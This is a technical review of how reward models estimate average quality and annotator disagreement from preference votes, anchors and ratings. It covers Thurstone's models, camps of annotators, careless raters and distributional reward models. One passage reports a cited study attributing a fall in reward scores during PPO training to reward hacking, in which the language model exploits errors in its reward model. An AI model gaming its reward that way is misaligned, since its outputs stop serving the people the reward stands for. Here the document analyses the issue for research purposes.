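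Unequal dispersions were a practical concern in this literature. Burros (1955), in *The Estimation of the Discriminal Dispersion in the Method of Successive Intervals*, derived a simple formula for them and applied it to ratings that Edwards and Thurstone had published. Allowing for unequal dispersions halved the average discrepancy between the model and the data, although the extra parameters alone would account for some of that improvement. Rimoldi and Hormaeche, in *The Law of Comparative Judgment in the Successive Intervals and Graphic Rating Scale Methods*, independently derived the same formula from different assumptions. Schönemann and Tucker (1967), in *A Maximum Likelihood Solution for the Method of Successive Intervals*, estimated the averages, boundaries and dispersions together, even when some ratings were missing.

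### Thresholds that vary between annotators

One annotator may call "excellent" what another calls "usable". Suppose each annotator shifts both anchors by a personal amount that averages zero, has variance q and is unrelated to taste. As with the unsteady cut-offs in recognition memory, this adds q to every variance, so the formula returns √(σ² + q) instead of σ. The averages remain correct, but every estimated dispersion is too large, and the smallest are inflated most in proportion.

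| Standard deviation of the personal shift | Apparent dispersion of A | Apparent dispersion of C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.61 | 1.6 |

The difference between the two variances is 8 in every row, so it still shows that C is more contested than A. The averages are also distorted if one anchor is vaguer than the other. Adams and Messick cite a model by Torgerson in which each boundary has its own variance. If annotators agree on the lower anchor but their upper anchors have a variance of 3, the formula gives A an average of 0.33 and a dispersion of 1.33 instead of 0 and 1.

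Forced choices provide a partial check, because a personal shift affects both responses equally and cancels. With a shift of standard deviation 1, the anchors suggest variances of 2 for A and 10 for C, or 12 in total, while the vote implies a pair variance of 10. Half the gap is 1, which is q. But the data would look the same if there were no shift and A and C had true variances of 2 and 10 with a covariance of 1. An annotator with strict thresholds gives the same answers as one who thinks less of every response. A similar gap on every pair would suggest a general difference of this kind, whereas a gap on only some pairs would point to shared features of those responses.

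Thresholds can also change with the prompt. If annotators space the anchors twice as far apart when they rate political answers, those answers will seem half as dispersed as they are, and their averages will shrink towards the midpoint of the anchors. A plot of normal scores won't show this, because stretching all the boundaries on a prompt leaves the points on a straight line. So anchors give a common unit across prompts only if the thresholds mean the same on every prompt.

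### Reward models trained with anchors

Fang and colleagues built the two-anchor formula into a reward model that outputs an average and a variance for each response. They trained it with one loss on the vote shares and a second, weighted 0.1, for predicting whether a response fell below both anchors, between them or above both.

They first tested the method on artificial data. For each response, they drew a latent value from a normal distribution with known mean and spread, then compared that value with the two anchors. Over 20 runs, the anchored model recovered both the mean and the spread, unlike the models trained only on preferences. When they changed up to 40% of the anchor labels at random, its estimates worsened but remained better than those of the variance model without anchors. Each response needed only one random label, because the network could pool labels from similar responses.

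Their theorem on sample size is less useful in practice. The error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the averages and dispersions vary with them. With ten features and α = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data, and a language model has thousands of features.

Fang and colleagues used four preference datasets for the real tests. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain human votes, while PersonalLLM uses ten reward models in place of human annotators. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs whose votes split evenly. None of the datasets came with anchor labels, so they generated their own using a reward model called Skywork and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models scored each response on six qualities,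 such as factual correctness. The anchors were the 25th and 75th percentiles of each model's scores.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better response in a pair a higher score. The last column gives the range across the three sources of anchor labels. Sizes are for the underlying Llama model, in billions of parameters.

| Training data and size | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Variance model, no anchors | Variance model, anchors |
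|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

Anchors helped most on MultiPref, where the best 3B model scored about nine points higher than the variance model without anchors and six points higher than the strongest baseline. The gains were much smaller on HelpSteer2 with the 8B model and on PersonalLLM with the 1B model. They nearly disappeared on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, where the 8B models trained on MultiPref with anchors scored 60.5% to 61.3%, compared with 60.9% without anchors and 60.4% for Bradley–Terry. With the 1B model, using only half of the anchor labels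 reduced RewardBench accuracy only slightly.

Fang and colleagues also used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to choose responses and to train language models. In best-of-N selection, a small language model generated up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, then scored the selected answers. The anchored reward models selected answers with higher UltraRM-13b scores than the baselines did. Ranking answers by a low quantile of the reward distribution, which penalizes large dispersion, raised these scores further.

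They then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for increasing a reward model's scores. Training stayed stable with the anchored models. UltraRM's scores soon fell with the unanchored variance model and the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Fang and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking, where the language model exploits errors in the reward model.

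### Whose disagreement is it?

These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence that the models learned how much people disagree. RewardBench accuracy depends only on the averages, not the dispersions, so the anchored models must have learned better averages. The anchor labels give direct information about those averages. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the two DeepSeek models score 86.1% and 81.7%, so an anchored model learns partly from a source that already outscores most of the baselines.

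Fang and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a model with the same anchor labels and one fixed dispersion for all responses, so the gain could come from the additional supervision, the separate variances or both. The improvement goes beyond imitating the judge that supplied the labels, since one 3B model trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels reached 83.8%, two points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself.

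The labels contain no human disagreement. Each source scored a response once, and Fang and colleagues compared that single score with the two anchors. The DeepSeek models ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness. A given response therefore falls between the anchors always or never, whereas in the theorem G falls between them for 68% of annotators. For a response with an average of 0 that always falls between the anchors, the model gives the observed label a probability of 68% if the dispersion is 1, 95% if it is 0.5 and nearly 100% if it is 0.25. The anchor loss therefore favors a dispersion of zero whenever the network can predict the judge's score. A larger dispersion reduces the loss only where the network is unsure of that score.

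The human votes still affect the dispersions through the preference loss, but the fitted values depend on the judge's averages. Suppose the anchor labels fix the averages and the annotators prefer C to A 64% of the time. If the judge puts C 1.13 above A, the best-fitting pair dispersion is 3.16. If the judge overrates C by putting it 2.26 above A, the pair dispersion doubles to 6.3, although the annotators are the same. An analyst could then mistake the judge's error for human disagreement.

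Fang and colleagues found that fitted averages and dispersions were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them, and concluded that anchors separate quality from uncertainty. But a weaker correlation doesn't show that the dispersions are right, because people may in fact disagree more about better answers, or about worse ones. None of the tests on real data compares a response's fitted dispersion with the spread of human opinions about it. The selection and PPO results don't provide that comparison either, since UltraRM gives each answer a single score. Avoiding answers with large dispersions would raise that score even if dispersion only marked places where the reward model was likely to be wrong.

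Using a different judge could also change the labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 language-model judges score essays and found that their severity spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On a second set of essays, the judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained humans differed by about 1%. Setting the anchors at percentiles of each judge's own scores removes a constant difference in severity, but the anchors then mean "top quarter of this dataset" and "bottom quarter", so the unit changes with the dataset. Percentile anchors also don't remove differences that depend on the question. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate-speech ratings, found that language models seemed to read severe items more literally than people did while applying the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

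### Labels that would meet the conditions

The theorem requires the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from the relevant population would pass a response at each anchor, so each label must be one person's judgment. Majority labels would give the wrong probability because a large panel's majority would pass C at the lower anchor every time, although only 76% of annotators would. Repeated samples from a single language-model judge are also unsuitable because their spread measures that judge's own inconsistency. Even with human labels, the dispersion combines persistent disagreement with momentary inconsistency, and separating them requires repeated judgments from the same people.

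The original HelpSteer2 ratings come close to settling the matter. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. When the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, they added two more annotators, and they kept only the three ratings that agreed best. They then removed prompts on which the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

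Keeping only the three closest ratings makes sense if disagreement is noise, but it removes disagreement that the two-anchor formula is meant to measure. If five annotators rate a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, keeping only 3, 4 and 4 lowers the standard deviation from 1.6 to 0.5 and raises the average from 2.4 to 3.7. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa that is 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.71 after the improvements and 0.79 after the last filter. Clearer guidelines contributed to the first increase and may have brought the annotators' thresholds closer together. But the filtering raised agreement by dropping people and ratings that disagreed, so the final figure doesn't show how well the thresholds match.

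People also use the same rating scale in different ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, point out that an average rating therefore mixes an item's quality with the annotators' habits. They had 15 experts judge Chinese paintings both in pairs and on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings) than on ratings (0.70). Constant differences in strictness can't explain this gap, because they don't affect an expert's ranking. More likely causes are the many ties on a five-point scale and shifts in a person's thresholds as they rate.

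If the data record who gave each rating, a developer can correct for some of these differences. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 people who had rated language-model responses from 0 to 100 in the PRISM dataset. For each person, the method fits an offset and slope that convert a reward model's score into that person's rating, then pulls both towards the population average if the person gave few ratings. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, mostly through the offsets. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3% because adding an offset or multiplying by a positive slope doesn't reorder the responses.

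*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses rater models from educational testing to separate quality from severity and from centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. Centrality only changes the unit if everyone avoids the extremes equally. If some people do so more than others, the anchors are further apart for them, and a single pair of thresholds no longer describes the group. Such corrections can also remove real disagreement, because someone who gives low ratings may be strict or may dislike the style that all the responses share.

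Thresholds also move over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Suppose standards rise steadily by one unit during a project. If the judgments of each response are spread evenly over the project, drift adds only 1/12 to the variance, and A's dispersion rises from 1 to 1.04. If annotators judge A at the start and C at the end, C's measured lead over A falls from 1.13 to 0.13. Randomizing the order prevents this error in C's lead, and including the same few reference responses in every batch lets the developer measure the drift and subtract it.

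## What if annotators form camps, or some are less consistent?

Two anchors determine the average and spread of latent values only if those values follow a distribution of known shape, usually the normal distribution. Thurstone excluded groups split by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen, and a language model's users can be split in the same way by a long answer, a joke or a refusal. The formulas also assume that all annotators are equally careful. If either assumption fails, the estimates can be precise without accurately describing any of the annotators.

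### Two populations behind a 60–40 vote

Suppose a response, K, beats A in 60% of anonymous votes. Everyone could be unsure, with K's average 0.36 above A's and both dispersions equal to 1, so that each annotator picks K about 60% of the time. Or the annotators could form two firm camps. K's average is then 4 for 60% of them and −4 for the other 40%, and each person's judgments vary with a dispersion of 1. Nearly everyone always picks the response their camp prefers, which is K in the larger camp and A in the smaller one.

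Votes against other responses can distinguish the two populations, although Saravanan and colleagues proved that votes on this pair alone can't. The table shows K's share against opponents that everyone judges alike, each with a dispersion of 1.

| Opponent's average | Everyone unsure | Two camps | Normal curve with the camps' average and dispersion | Normal curve fitted to the camps' votes at −2 and 0 |
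|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 100% | 97% | 95% | 69% |
| −2 | 95% | 63% | 75% | 63% |
| 0 (A) | 60% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 12% | 55% | 39% | 57% |
| 6 | 0% | 5% | 11% | 50% |

With two camps, K's share barely changes as the opponent's average rises from −2 to 2, because one camp prefers K to every opponent in this range and the other prefers every one of them to K. A normal curve with K's true average of 0.8 and dispersion of 4.0 is off by more than 10 percentage points at each end of the range. It also places 29% of judgments of K between −1 and 2, when only about 1% fall there.

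An analyst who had only the votes at −2 and 0 would do worse. From those votes, the normal formula gives K an average of 6 and a dispersion of 24, which implies that K would tie with an opponent that actually beats it 95% of the time. Anchors can produce even larger errors. In this case, 60.05% of annotators pass K at a threshold of −1 and 59.92% at a threshold of +1, so the two-anchor formula gives K an average of about 145 and a dispersion of about 570.

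Thurstone described a check that would catch this, similar to Adams and Messick's test for ratings. A spacing that makes one response's values look normal should do the same for the other responses. On a scale built from K's votes, the opponents at −2, 0 and 2 almost coincide. But when those opponents are compared directly, the one at 2 beats the one at 0 in 92% of votes, so this scale conflicts with the one built from direct votes. Thurstone also suggested trying triangular and other curves, and thought that showing which one fits best would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. The check needs several opponents spread over the range, and the same camps must not disagree about those opponents.

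### What pairs reveal about the shape

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the Choice Axiom, a rule for choices from sets of any size. Each option has a weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with e^reward as the weight.

Luce noticed that for pairs his rule and Thurstone's Case V make nearly the same predictions. A suitably scaled logistic curve stays within one percentage point of the normal curve everywhere. Adams and Messick had already shown that a Thurstone model with independent latent values matches Luce's rule exactly for pairs when the difference between two latent values follows a logistic distribution. This condition does not determine the distribution of the latent values.

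One answer is the double exponential distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that it is not the only answer for pairs. Its mirror image also works. Annotators occasionally love a response under the original curve and occasionally hate one under the mirror image. The difference between two independent values has the same distribution in both cases, because reversing the curve only swaps the roles of the two responses. Paired comparisons therefore determine the distribution of differences but not always the distribution of values.

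Choices among three options can separate the two curves. Suppose one response beats each of two equally good rivals 75% of the time. It would be chosen from all three 60% of the time under the double exponential curve and 64% under its mirror image, a difference that would take about 500 choices to detect. Yellott proved that only the double exponential satisfies Luce's rule for both pairs and triples.

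The paper also derives the curve from a weaker requirement. Someone chooses either among coffee, tea and milk or among k identical cups of each. If the chance of choosing coffee never depends on k, the values must follow a double exponential distribution. If they were normally distributed, the favorite drink's share would grow with k.

Case V is an exception to the ambiguity of pairs, since no other shape can reproduce all its pair predictions. This is of little practical help because the logistic curve's predictions differ from Case V's by less than a percentage point. Triples don't settle every case either. In *On a Functional Equation Related to Thurstone Models* (1978), Yellott disproved his earlier conjecture by constructing two different distributions that can't be distinguished by any choice experiment with three objects. Both have many narrow, evenly spaced peaks, so they are unlikely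 to describe anyone's opinions.

These theorems assume that every response has a distribution of the same shape and that values are independent. Camps violate both assumptions. K's distribution has two peaks while A's has one, and people who like K for its length will probably like other long answers. Describing camps requires a model of the annotators as well as the responses.

### Annotator types

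Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, model each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of known response features, such as relevance and style. Annotators choose according to Luce's rule, and their weights, β, follow an unknown distribution f, which may be smooth or consist of a few types. The question is whether choices from an unlimited number of annotators determine f when each annotator makes only one.

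With pairs they do not. If half the annotators have weights β and half have −β, every pair splits 50–50, whatever β is. The argument extends to uneven splits. For a pair whose reward difference is z under β, camps of 60% and 40% give

0.6σ(z) + 0.4σ(−z) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(z),

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). A population in which 20% have weights β and 80% are indifferent gives 0.2σ(z) + 0.8 × 0.5, which is the same number. The two populations agree on every pair for every prompt, so adding responses does not help.

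Suppose the only feature is length, scored 1, 0 and −1 for a long, a medium and a short answer, and β is 3.

| | 60% want long, 40% want short | 20% want long, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Long beats medium | 59% | 59% |
| Long beats short | 60% | 60% |
| Medium beats short | 59% | 59% |
| Long is best of three | 57% | 46% |
| Medium is best of three | 5% | 28% |
| Short is best of three | 38% | 27% |

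If a developer gave everyone long answers, 40% of the first population would object, but nobody in the second would be annoyed. Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers a few dozen times would show which population the developer has, because almost nobody in the camps would pick the medium-length answer.

The difference comes from the symmetry of the logistic curve. When the options' features are close to zero, an analyst can expand the choice probabilities in powers of β. All the even powers cancel when there are two options, but the squared term remains when there are three. An analyst can therefore learn the average weights from pairs, but not the average squared weights, which measure how far tastes spread.

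Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and others proved in 2012, under which three or more options determine f. It has three further conditions:

- The moments of f (the averages of its powers) must not grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The options' features must vary freely in every direction around zero, so that the data include small differences of every kind.
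- Annotators' weights must be independent of the features they see, which random assignment of prompts and responses would ensure.

The condition on features is hard to meet for text. Two answers rarely differ in tone alone, and a developer who samples both from one language model gets little variation in some feature directions. The theorem also assumes Luce's rule and a linear reward. It extends the advantage of best-of-three choices to almost any distribution of tastes, whereas the earlier result for correlated values assumed a normal distribution.

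In practice, the paper groups annotators by alternating between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and training a separate language model for each type, giving more weight to its likely members. In a simulated test, 30% of users had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite and 40% had a third, and each user made one choice among short self-descriptions. For the two opposed personalities, models trained on best-of-three choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for models trained on pairs. For the third personality, models trained on pairs did slightly better, 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%. The gain for the opposed personalities fits the theory but is small, and part of it may arise because one choice among three contains more information than one choice between two.

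### When a few types still can't be recovered

If annotators fall into a few types, each with its own rewards, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models describes their paired comparisons, and a mixture of Plackett–Luce models describes their rankings. In a Plackett–Luce model, an annotator picks a favorite by Luce's rule, then a favorite among the rest, and so on.

The 60–40 example shows that anonymous pairs can fail to identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types, however many responses there are. Full rankings are more informative, but three fixed responses can still be too few. Two types then have five unknowns (two reward differences each, plus the share of annotators in one type), and the rankings have five free probabilities, but matching counts again don't guarantee a unique answer.

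Suppose both types regard A and B as equal and differ only about K. The rankings then reveal just how often K comes first, second and third, which is two free numbers for three unknowns. These two populations produce exactly the same rankings, apart from rounding:

| | Type that likes K less | Type that likes K more |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 50% of annotators, who prefer K to A 33% of the time | 50%, who prefer K to A 89% of the time |
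| Population 2 | 62% of annotators, who prefer K to A 40% of the time | 38%, who prefer K to A 95% of the time |

Adding a fourth response of the same quality as A and B makes the two populations' choices differ slightly. K would be chosen as the best of the four 43.5% of the time in one population and 44.1% in the other, and telling these apart would take about 26,000 choices. The theorem of Fox and others avoids the problem by letting features vary across many sets of options. A developer who wants to know how large each camp is should therefore vary the responses or link several answers from each person, not just collect more rankings of the same three responses.

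### One model for a divided population

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons cannot, in general, reveal how responses rank by average reward. A developer might need only this ranking, and not the annotators' types, to train a model to favor the response with the highest average reward. The result holds with two or more types and any continuous curve linking reward differences to choices. Thurstone's Case III avoids this limit only by assuming that tastes follow a normal distribution.

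They also show that, with unlimited data, DPO instead ranks responses by Borda count, the share of votes that a response wins against the opponents in the dataset. In one of their examples, three equally common types of annotator rate short, medium and long summaries.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

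The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it highest because it wins 50.3% of votes against each of the others. Two annotator types slightly prefer it to each of the others, and in the vote count this outweighs one type's strong preference against it.

Borda count also depends on which opponents the developer includes. In another example with two types, raising one response's share of the sampled opponents from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that a different mix of opponents could change the ranking of answers for 306 of the questions.

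Linking two answers by the same person allows a partial correction. If m is the average margin and V is the variance of the margin across types, then

vote share ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. It is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the share towards 50%. Exact repeats would identify V, but Shirali and colleagues propose training a network on pairs of different questions that one person answered, and then asking it to predict the answers to a repeated question. That saves the cost of repeats but relies on the network to extrapolate.

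The correction works for mild disagreement but fails when annotators form firm camps. If the margin is +3 for 60% of annotators and −3 for the other 40%, the true vote share is 59%, but the approximation gives 36%, which is on the wrong side of 50%.

If a developer knows the types and can ask a panel with one member of each about every pair, training only on the unanimous panels recovers the average margin exactly. For each type, the odds of choosing B over A are e raised to that type's margin. The odds of a unanimous choice of B rather than a unanimous choice of A are the product of these odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the margins. With two equal camps at +3 and −3, however, only 9% of panels are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right answer must discard every panel that disagrees.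 They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the models instead.

In a test with three simulated annotator types, who wanted long, short or medium-length text, training on unanimous panels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulation redrew each panel's answers until they were unanimous, so this comparison doesn't count the discarded labels.

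### Careless annotators

Averaging rewards across types assumes everyone's rewards have the same unit. The Bradley–Terry formula sets this common unit by assuming everyone's choices are equally noisy, but some annotators read less carefully than others.

Careless annotators can make an ordinary response look contested. Response B from the earlier examples has a dispersion of 1 and wins 64% of votes against A and 99% against D, the plainly bad answer. If a fifth of the annotators who judge B answer at random, these shares fall to 61% and 89%. An analyst who knows the true values of A and D, and assumes no carelessness, would then estimate B's dispersion at 2.9, close to C's 3. Assigning annotators to pairs at random would spread the carelessness over all responses, so B would stand out less.

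If the data records who made each comparison, a developer can give each annotator a scale, a number that multiplies every reward difference. Choices become more consistent as the scale rises from zero, where they are random. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes three nested models, in which the scale is the same for everyone, differs between annotators, or also depends on the context.

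Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the scale a function of observed traits, x, such as age or education:

P(B beats A) = σ(s(x) × (r_B − r_A)), where s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x).

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and training estimates γ together with the rewards. If ψ₀ were zero everywhere, doubling γ and halving all the rewards would change nothing, so a fixed, nonzero ψ₀ is needed to set the unit of reward. ψ₀ must also not duplicate anything in ψ, because combining an adjustable constant with a fixed one would leave that unit undetermined again. The traits and the responses must both vary enough to separate their effects.

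Suppose ψ₀ is 1 and experts have a scale of 1 + γ. If γ is 1, experts have twice the log odds of novices on every pair. So if novices prefer the better response 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on three pairs, experts prefer it 69%, 84% and 94% of the time. If experts instead chose it 69%, 84% and 70% of the time, no single scale could fit, and the two groups would have to differ in taste.

The model also allows negative scales, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. But an annotator with a scale of −1 makes the same choices as one who sincerely holds the opposite preferences. If older and younger annotators form opposed camps, the model can fit both with one reward function by giving one group a negative scale. The data can't be used to tell which camp is irrational, since the sign follows from the choice of ψ₀.

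Liu and colleagues estimate the rewards and the scale in alternating steps, because the loss is convex in each but not in both together. Their guarantees require a starting point close to the truth. They also calculate confidence intervals for the rewards and propose choosing the response with the highest lower limit. This guards against estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate, but it can still select a response that annotators disagree about, because more data does not reduce their disagreement.

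### Can scale be separated from taste?

Researchers who model consumer and travel choices have long argued about this. Jordan Louviere and others suggested that much apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale. Several groups then built models with a separate random scale for each person, of which the generalized multinomial logit is the best known. It often fitted better than models without such a scale, and many researchers concluded that it had separated taste from scale.

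Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this conclusion is mistaken. If an annotator has scale α and weights β, choices depend only on the product αβ. Someone with weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity chooses exactly like someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 and twice the scale. A model that lets these products vary freely across people, with any correlations between them, already includes variation in scale. Adding a random scale only changes the shape of the distribution, and a more flexible shape can fit better for reasons unrelated to consistency.

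*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes variation in scale as one source of correlation among the weights, because more consistent people have larger weights on everything. Tastes can also be correlated for other reasons. In one of the paper's examples, some buyers of efficient appliances respond strongly to both rebates and financing, while others want rebates because they dislike borrowing. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine these effects with any variation in scale, and the choice data cannot separate them. With ten weights, the usual generalized model replaces 45 possible correlations with one parameter, which picks up whatever correlation exists.

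This argument is sound for random scales, and it also applies to the theorem on best-of-three choices, which identifies a distribution f of products of scale and taste. Choices can reveal only relative taste, such as how much brevity a person would give up for a gain in accuracy. Both people in the example above would accept the same trade, but a third person with weights of 1 and 2 would not. Fitting a mixture model to careful and careless annotators who want the same things will produce two "types" with proportional rewards, so a developer should check for proportionality before calling them camps.

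Knowing each group's preferences relative to its own noise is not enough to average them across groups. Suppose half the annotators have a margin of +2 for a long answer and half have a margin of −1, both in Bradley–Terry units. If both halves are equally noisy, the average is +0.5 and the long answer wins. If the second half are twice as noisy, their margin in the first half's units is −2 and the average is zero. If they are three times as noisy, the short answer wins. Repeating the questions can't show which of these cases holds, just as it can't distinguish a small margin from a hard question.

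Hess and Rose exempt two approaches from their criticism. One ties the scale to measured traits, as Liu and colleagues do, although Hess and Rose warn that the scale may then absorb differences in taste that the model leaves out. The other adds measurements, besides the choices, that also depend on the scale. A developer could get these from questions with an agreed answer, such as a correct proof against one with an obvious error. If everyone sees the same margin, differences in accuracy reflect consistency. These differences can be used to correct the scale on contested pairs only if annotators' consistency carries over from one kind of task to another, such as from judging proofs to judging jokes.

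### Identifiers, shared questions and features

If annotators answer some of the same questions, we can use identifiers to find camps without asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose two camps make up shares w and 1 − w of the annotators, and each person's answers are independent given their camp. Let δᵢ be the difference between the camps' probabilities of choosing the first response on question i. The covariance between answers to questions i and j is then w(1 − w)δᵢδⱼ.

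Two shared questions are too few to identify two camps, because they give three free probabilities for five unknowns. Three questions give seven probabilities for seven unknowns, and they identify both camps if the camps differ on every question. For example, suppose 60% of annotators choose the long answer 90% of the time and the other 40% choose it 10% of the time. Each question then splits 58–42. Over three questions, 44% of annotators always choose the long answer and 29% never do, compared with 20% and 7% if every annotator had the same 58% chance of choosing it. Distinguishing two camps from a continuous range of tastes requires more answers per person.

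Response features make it possible to compare annotators who never judged the same pair. If one annotator prefers the longer answer on cooking prompts and another prefers it on legal prompts, a length feature shows that they have something in common. Chidambaram and colleagues show that paired comparisons alone identify one person's weights on the features if the pairs differ in as many independent ways as there are features, and if the analyst knows that person's choice probability on each pair. This is feasible with three interpretable features, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. No annotator will judge that many pairs, so a developer has to assume that tastes vary along only a few directions, and camps that differ in some other way will look like noise.

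## Do current reward models and datasets meet these conditions?

Several research groups have built reward models that predict a distribution for each response instead of a single number. Most of their training losses are versions of Thurstone's formula, so the results above apply to them directly. If training uses only choices between two responses, the data barely constrain the predicted variances. Strength labels and individual ratings constrain the variances more, and some public datasets include such labels or ratings.

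### Losses that use only choices

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced this kind of reward model in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They wanted to detect hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model cannot see, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. Their mean-and-variance model outputs an average μ and a dispersion σ for each response. When an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

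−ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

This is the unequal-variance model written as a loss, so it has the same ambiguities. With two responses per prompt, information about the dispersions can come only from features that the network shares between prompts.

The model did well in an artificial test that avoids these problems. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. All the judges valued a number below 0.8 at its own size, while half valued a larger number at twice its size and the other half at zero. The model correctly gave large variances to the numbers above 0.8. But in this test every alternative was compared with all the others. The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which each conversation has two candidate replies and one label, which provided much less information for the same loss.

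Half of the HH-RLHF labels show which reply is more helpful and half show which is less harmful, but the reward model isn't told which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect with r², the variance of the averages divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The drop is in the expected direction, but the votes don't determine the level of r² when it is calculated across many prompts. For example, two prompts that each have responses like A, B and C have an r² of 0.06. Adding 10 to every average on the second prompt raises r² to 0.87 without changing any vote probability.

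*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines normal reward distributions with the logistic curve. The probability that A beats B is the average value of the logistic curve over a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². Fixing the size of the logistic noise does not separate the margin, μ_A − μ_B, from the dispersion. A 64% share for A fits either a margin of 0.58 with no dispersion or a margin of about 1.2 with a standard deviation of 3.

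Sun and colleagues argue that the variance comes from the shape of the logistic curve. For each label, narrowing the distributions lowers the loss if the model ranks the pair correctly, and widening them lowers it if the model ranks the pair wrongly. When a pair splits 64–36 and the model predicts 64%, the majority labels push the variance down exactly as strongly as the minority labels push it up, whatever the variance is. The final variance then depends on the starting values and on what the network has learned from other pairs.

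Other models replace the normal curve with a list of possible scores. In the categorical version of distributional preference learning, the network assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. The loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so spacing them differently would change the averages and variances but not the loss.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) scores responses from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for those digits. Its loss is the negative log probability that the chosen response scores strictly higher than the rejected one. Suppose two responses split the vote evenly and the first always scores 5. The loss is the same whether the second response's scores are split evenly between 4 and 6 or between 1 and 9, so its dispersion could be 1 or 4. The model can't represent general agreement that both responses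 deserve a 5, because neither would then ever score higher and the loss would be infinite.

The paper argues that a distribution with two peaks can capture disagreement between annotators. However, its 130,000 training examples come mainly from datasets that give one preferred response per pair, with no record of split votes. For such a pair, the loss is lowest when the chosen response always scores higher, so the loss gives no incentive to predict two peaks.

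Frick acknowledges the identification problem in a 2025 Berkeley thesis. According to Fang and colleagues, the discussion is brief, and the normal reward model performed about as well as a Bradley–Terry model in the thesis's experiments.

### Labels that supply a unit

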